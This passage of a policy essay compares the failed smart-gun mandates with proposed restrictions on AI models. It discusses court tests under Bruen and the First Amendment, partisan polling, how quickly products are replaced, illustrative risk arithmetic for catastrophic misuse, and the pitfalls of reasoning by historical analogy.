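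Two Supreme Court decisions in June 2022 undermined this argument. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the Court rejected tests that weigh a gun law's burdens against its benefits, and the next day it overruled *Casey*. Under *Bruen*, a court first asks whether the Second Amendment's text covers the restricted conduct. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. An old law can count as a precedent if it burdened gun owners in a comparable way for a comparable reason.

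Judges have disagreed about how this test applies to safety features. In *Boland v. Bonta* (2023), California defended its requirements for microstamping and other features by citing early laws on storing gunpowder. The judge replied that those laws aimed to prevent fires, not accidental shots (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2023). The judge also rejected a comparison with serial numbers because microstamping is much harder to do on a mass scale, an objection that would apply even more strongly to a fingerprint lock. In a 2025 Massachusetts case, however, a federal judge upheld a ban on selling guns without a device to prevent unauthorised use, and found support in the same kind of storage laws (Cohen, 2026). That case is on appeal.

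Cavataro's *Regulating Guns as Products* suggests a way around the history test. A rule that makes manufacturers report defects or add basic safety features hardly burdens gun users, so a court might never reach the historical question. If it did, the government could cite a royal charter of 1637, which let London's gunmakers test guns and destroy bad ones, and a Massachusetts law of 1805, which required makers to submit guns for testing. This is a good argument for requiring smart guns to work reliably, but a much weaker one for requiring every gun to be smart, because the lock affects owners every time they pick up the gun.

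An outright mandate would therefore probably lose in court. Cohen proposes a softer mandate that would require owners to store guns securely, either by buying a smart gun or by buying a safe. This version has a closer historical precedent, a 1782 law against keeping loaded guns in Boston houses, but Cohen still considers tax breaks safer legally and politically.

However, the Second Amendment explains little of what happened to smart guns. New Jersey's mandate and the boycotts of Colt and Smith & Wesson all came years before *Heller*. An AI mandate is more likely to survive in court than the gun record suggests, but the legal difference doesn't make customers any more likely to accept it.

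### Speech claims about AI

A hosted model's answers are mostly words, so they look like speech, but courts have barely begun to decide whether they count as speech under the law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to call it speech at that stage of the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

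If a higher court did rule that a model's output is speech, a law listing topics that models must refuse could be even harder to defend than a gun law. Courts apply their strictest test to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, and in 2011 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. Providers could still choose their own refusals, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

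Published weights are more like computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court applied a less strict test because the order targeted what the program did.

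Model weights would probably get less protection as speech than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. Researchers could reply that they communicate their results by publishing weights. No appeals court seems to have decided the question.

Chip controls face the fewest constitutional difficulties. A requirement to prove that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and a foreign company operating abroad generally can't claim constitutional rights.

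### Identity and party

Smart guns faced organised opposition that was much older than the technology, and people annoyed by a chatbot's refusals have nothing comparable. The National Rifle Association dates from 1871, and about a third of American adults own a gun. *Technologies of Violence* describes guns as markers of identity as well as tools. When New Jersey passed its mandate, opponents already had members, magazines and lobbyists, and in 2015 NRA-ILA was still warning that such a law would be "a massive gun ban".

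Recent polls also find support for AI rules in both parties. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and a survey described in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, for which ScienceBlog gives the party figures. It also includes June 2026 results from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter regulation, as reported by Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, and in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

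| Survey | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (Fort Worth Star-Telegram) | The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 64% | 76% |
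| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (Cawley) | AI should have guardrails | 77% | 82% |

Gun safety also polls well, which makes these figures less reassuring. Cohen cites a 2025 survey in which 74% of voters, including majorities of both parties, wanted the law to make owners lock up guns at home when not using them. When two dealers tried to sell the iP1, broad support didn't protect them from a small, determined minority.

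The AI questions also didn't include any personal tradeoff. Far fewer gun owners said they would buy a smart gun when a survey mentioned the extra cost. A more revealing AI poll would ask whether people would accept a chatbot that sometimes refused their own questions about medicines.

Americans already divide by party over who should make the rules for AI, and their trust seems to depend partly on which party is in power. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical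 than the GOP* (2026) found the same split over the US government in February 2026.

A model's trained behaviour can become a party issue, as Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal agencies showed. The order required agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. But in the same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the organised opposition to AI rules so far comes from the industry. Investors and executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

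For now, predicting the politics of AI restrictions from the history of smart guns would be too pessimistic. That could change if people came to see an AI safeguard as the other party's project, as many gun owners saw smart guns.

### Products that last a few years

The comparison fails on timing, because a rule on new products would spread much faster through AI than through guns. A gun can outlast its owner, so a rule on new guns takes decades to cover half the guns in circulation. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. If the number of chips stayed constant and owners replaced a sixth of them each year, a rule on new chips would cover half of them after three years. Companies retire hosted models even faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after launching it.

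This advantage is much smaller for open weights, because a file doesn't wear out. Most people move to newer models because they are better, but someone who needs only what an old model can do can keep using it indefinitely. For example, the release of a better model doesn't make an old model's help with a known poison any less dangerous.

Laws also go out of date easily when technology changes rapidly. New Jersey took more than sixteen years to repeal its mandate. At the rate OpenAI replaced GPT-4, a developer would replace eight generations of models in that time.

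### When one success could harm thousands

The deadliest shooting by one person in modern American history killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017. AI misuse could be much worse if a model helped somebody spread a disease or disable a power grid. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- ten people a year try to get a model's help with such an attack, for 20 years;
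- each one who gets it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe;
- a safeguard stops 95% of them, independently of one another.

Without the safeguard, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With it, each attempt has a 0.05 × 1%, or 0.05%, chance of causing a catastrophe, and the 20-year chance falls to 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%.

A smart gun that stopped 95% of unauthorised shots would be a success, because each shot it let through would harm only people nearby. In the AI example, an equally effective safeguard would be worth a great deal of money and inconvenience, but it would still leave a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Judging AI safeguards by the gun record would therefore undervalue imperfect restrictions while overestimating whether they are enough. The one-in-ten figure also assumes that attackers don't help each other. If the first to get through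 publishes the method, later ones may all succeed, as they can with an unlocked open model.

Delay also helps more when defenders can use the time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, 262 remain unfixed (1,000 × 0.8⁶), and after a year, 69. A restriction that attackers defeat after six months therefore keeps them from using about three-quarters of the flaws. For biological weapons, a delay helps only if governments use it for things like vaccines and outbreak detection.

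Defenders can't protect people from bullets the way they can patch software, but delaying access to a gun can still prevent suicides. Roughly nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, so a lock that keeps a teenager from a parent's gun for one night may prevent a death rather than just postpone it.

### Arguing from a failed case

With this many differences, some scholars would give up on analogies. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2018 that every common comparison for autonomous weapons, including those to soldiers and animals, misleads lawyers in some way. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that American leaders deciding to fight in Vietnam tended to choose historical precedents for superficial similarities and keep them when the evidence didn't fit.

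The main argument for analogies is that people will use them anyway, because AI has so little history of its own. In 2023 Matthijs Maas catalogued more than fifty analogies that people had applied to AI. Stating an analogy explicitly at least lets others criticize it. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to list the similarities and differences before drawing any lesson.

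But a careful list can't correct for a biased choice of case. The political scientist Barbara Geddes warned in 1990 that researchers who select cases by their outcome can easily mistake a feature those cases share for the cause of that outcome. Smart guns are an attractive case for critics of mandates because the mandate failed.

Child-resistant medicine caps would suggest the opposite lesson. They are also a built-in use restriction, and Congress authorised mandates for them in 1970. The federal test tolerates a false acceptance rate of up to 20% (young children who open the package within ten minutes) and a false rejection rate of up to 10% (older adults who fail to open it). Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US product safety regulator, estimated in 1996 that the caps had cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%. The burden is small because the caps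 are cheap and patients can ask the pharmacist for an ordinary one.

Writers can also simplify the smart gun story to suit a conclusion. Stevenson's *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment* blames both unreliable technology and a "legislative misstep" that would have banned all other guns. An opponent of mandates can quote only the second cause.

Judges have the same freedom when they look for historical precedents under *Bruen*. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent that Cavataro quotes, complained that the decision gave judges ample tools to "pick their friends out of history's crowd". One safeguard is to take a specific cause of failure from the gun case instead of a general conclusion. New Jersey's trigger clause gave companies a reason to stop a rival's first sale, and anyone can check an AI bill for the same incentive. The claim that mandates backfire is much broader, and the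 medicine caps are evidence against it.
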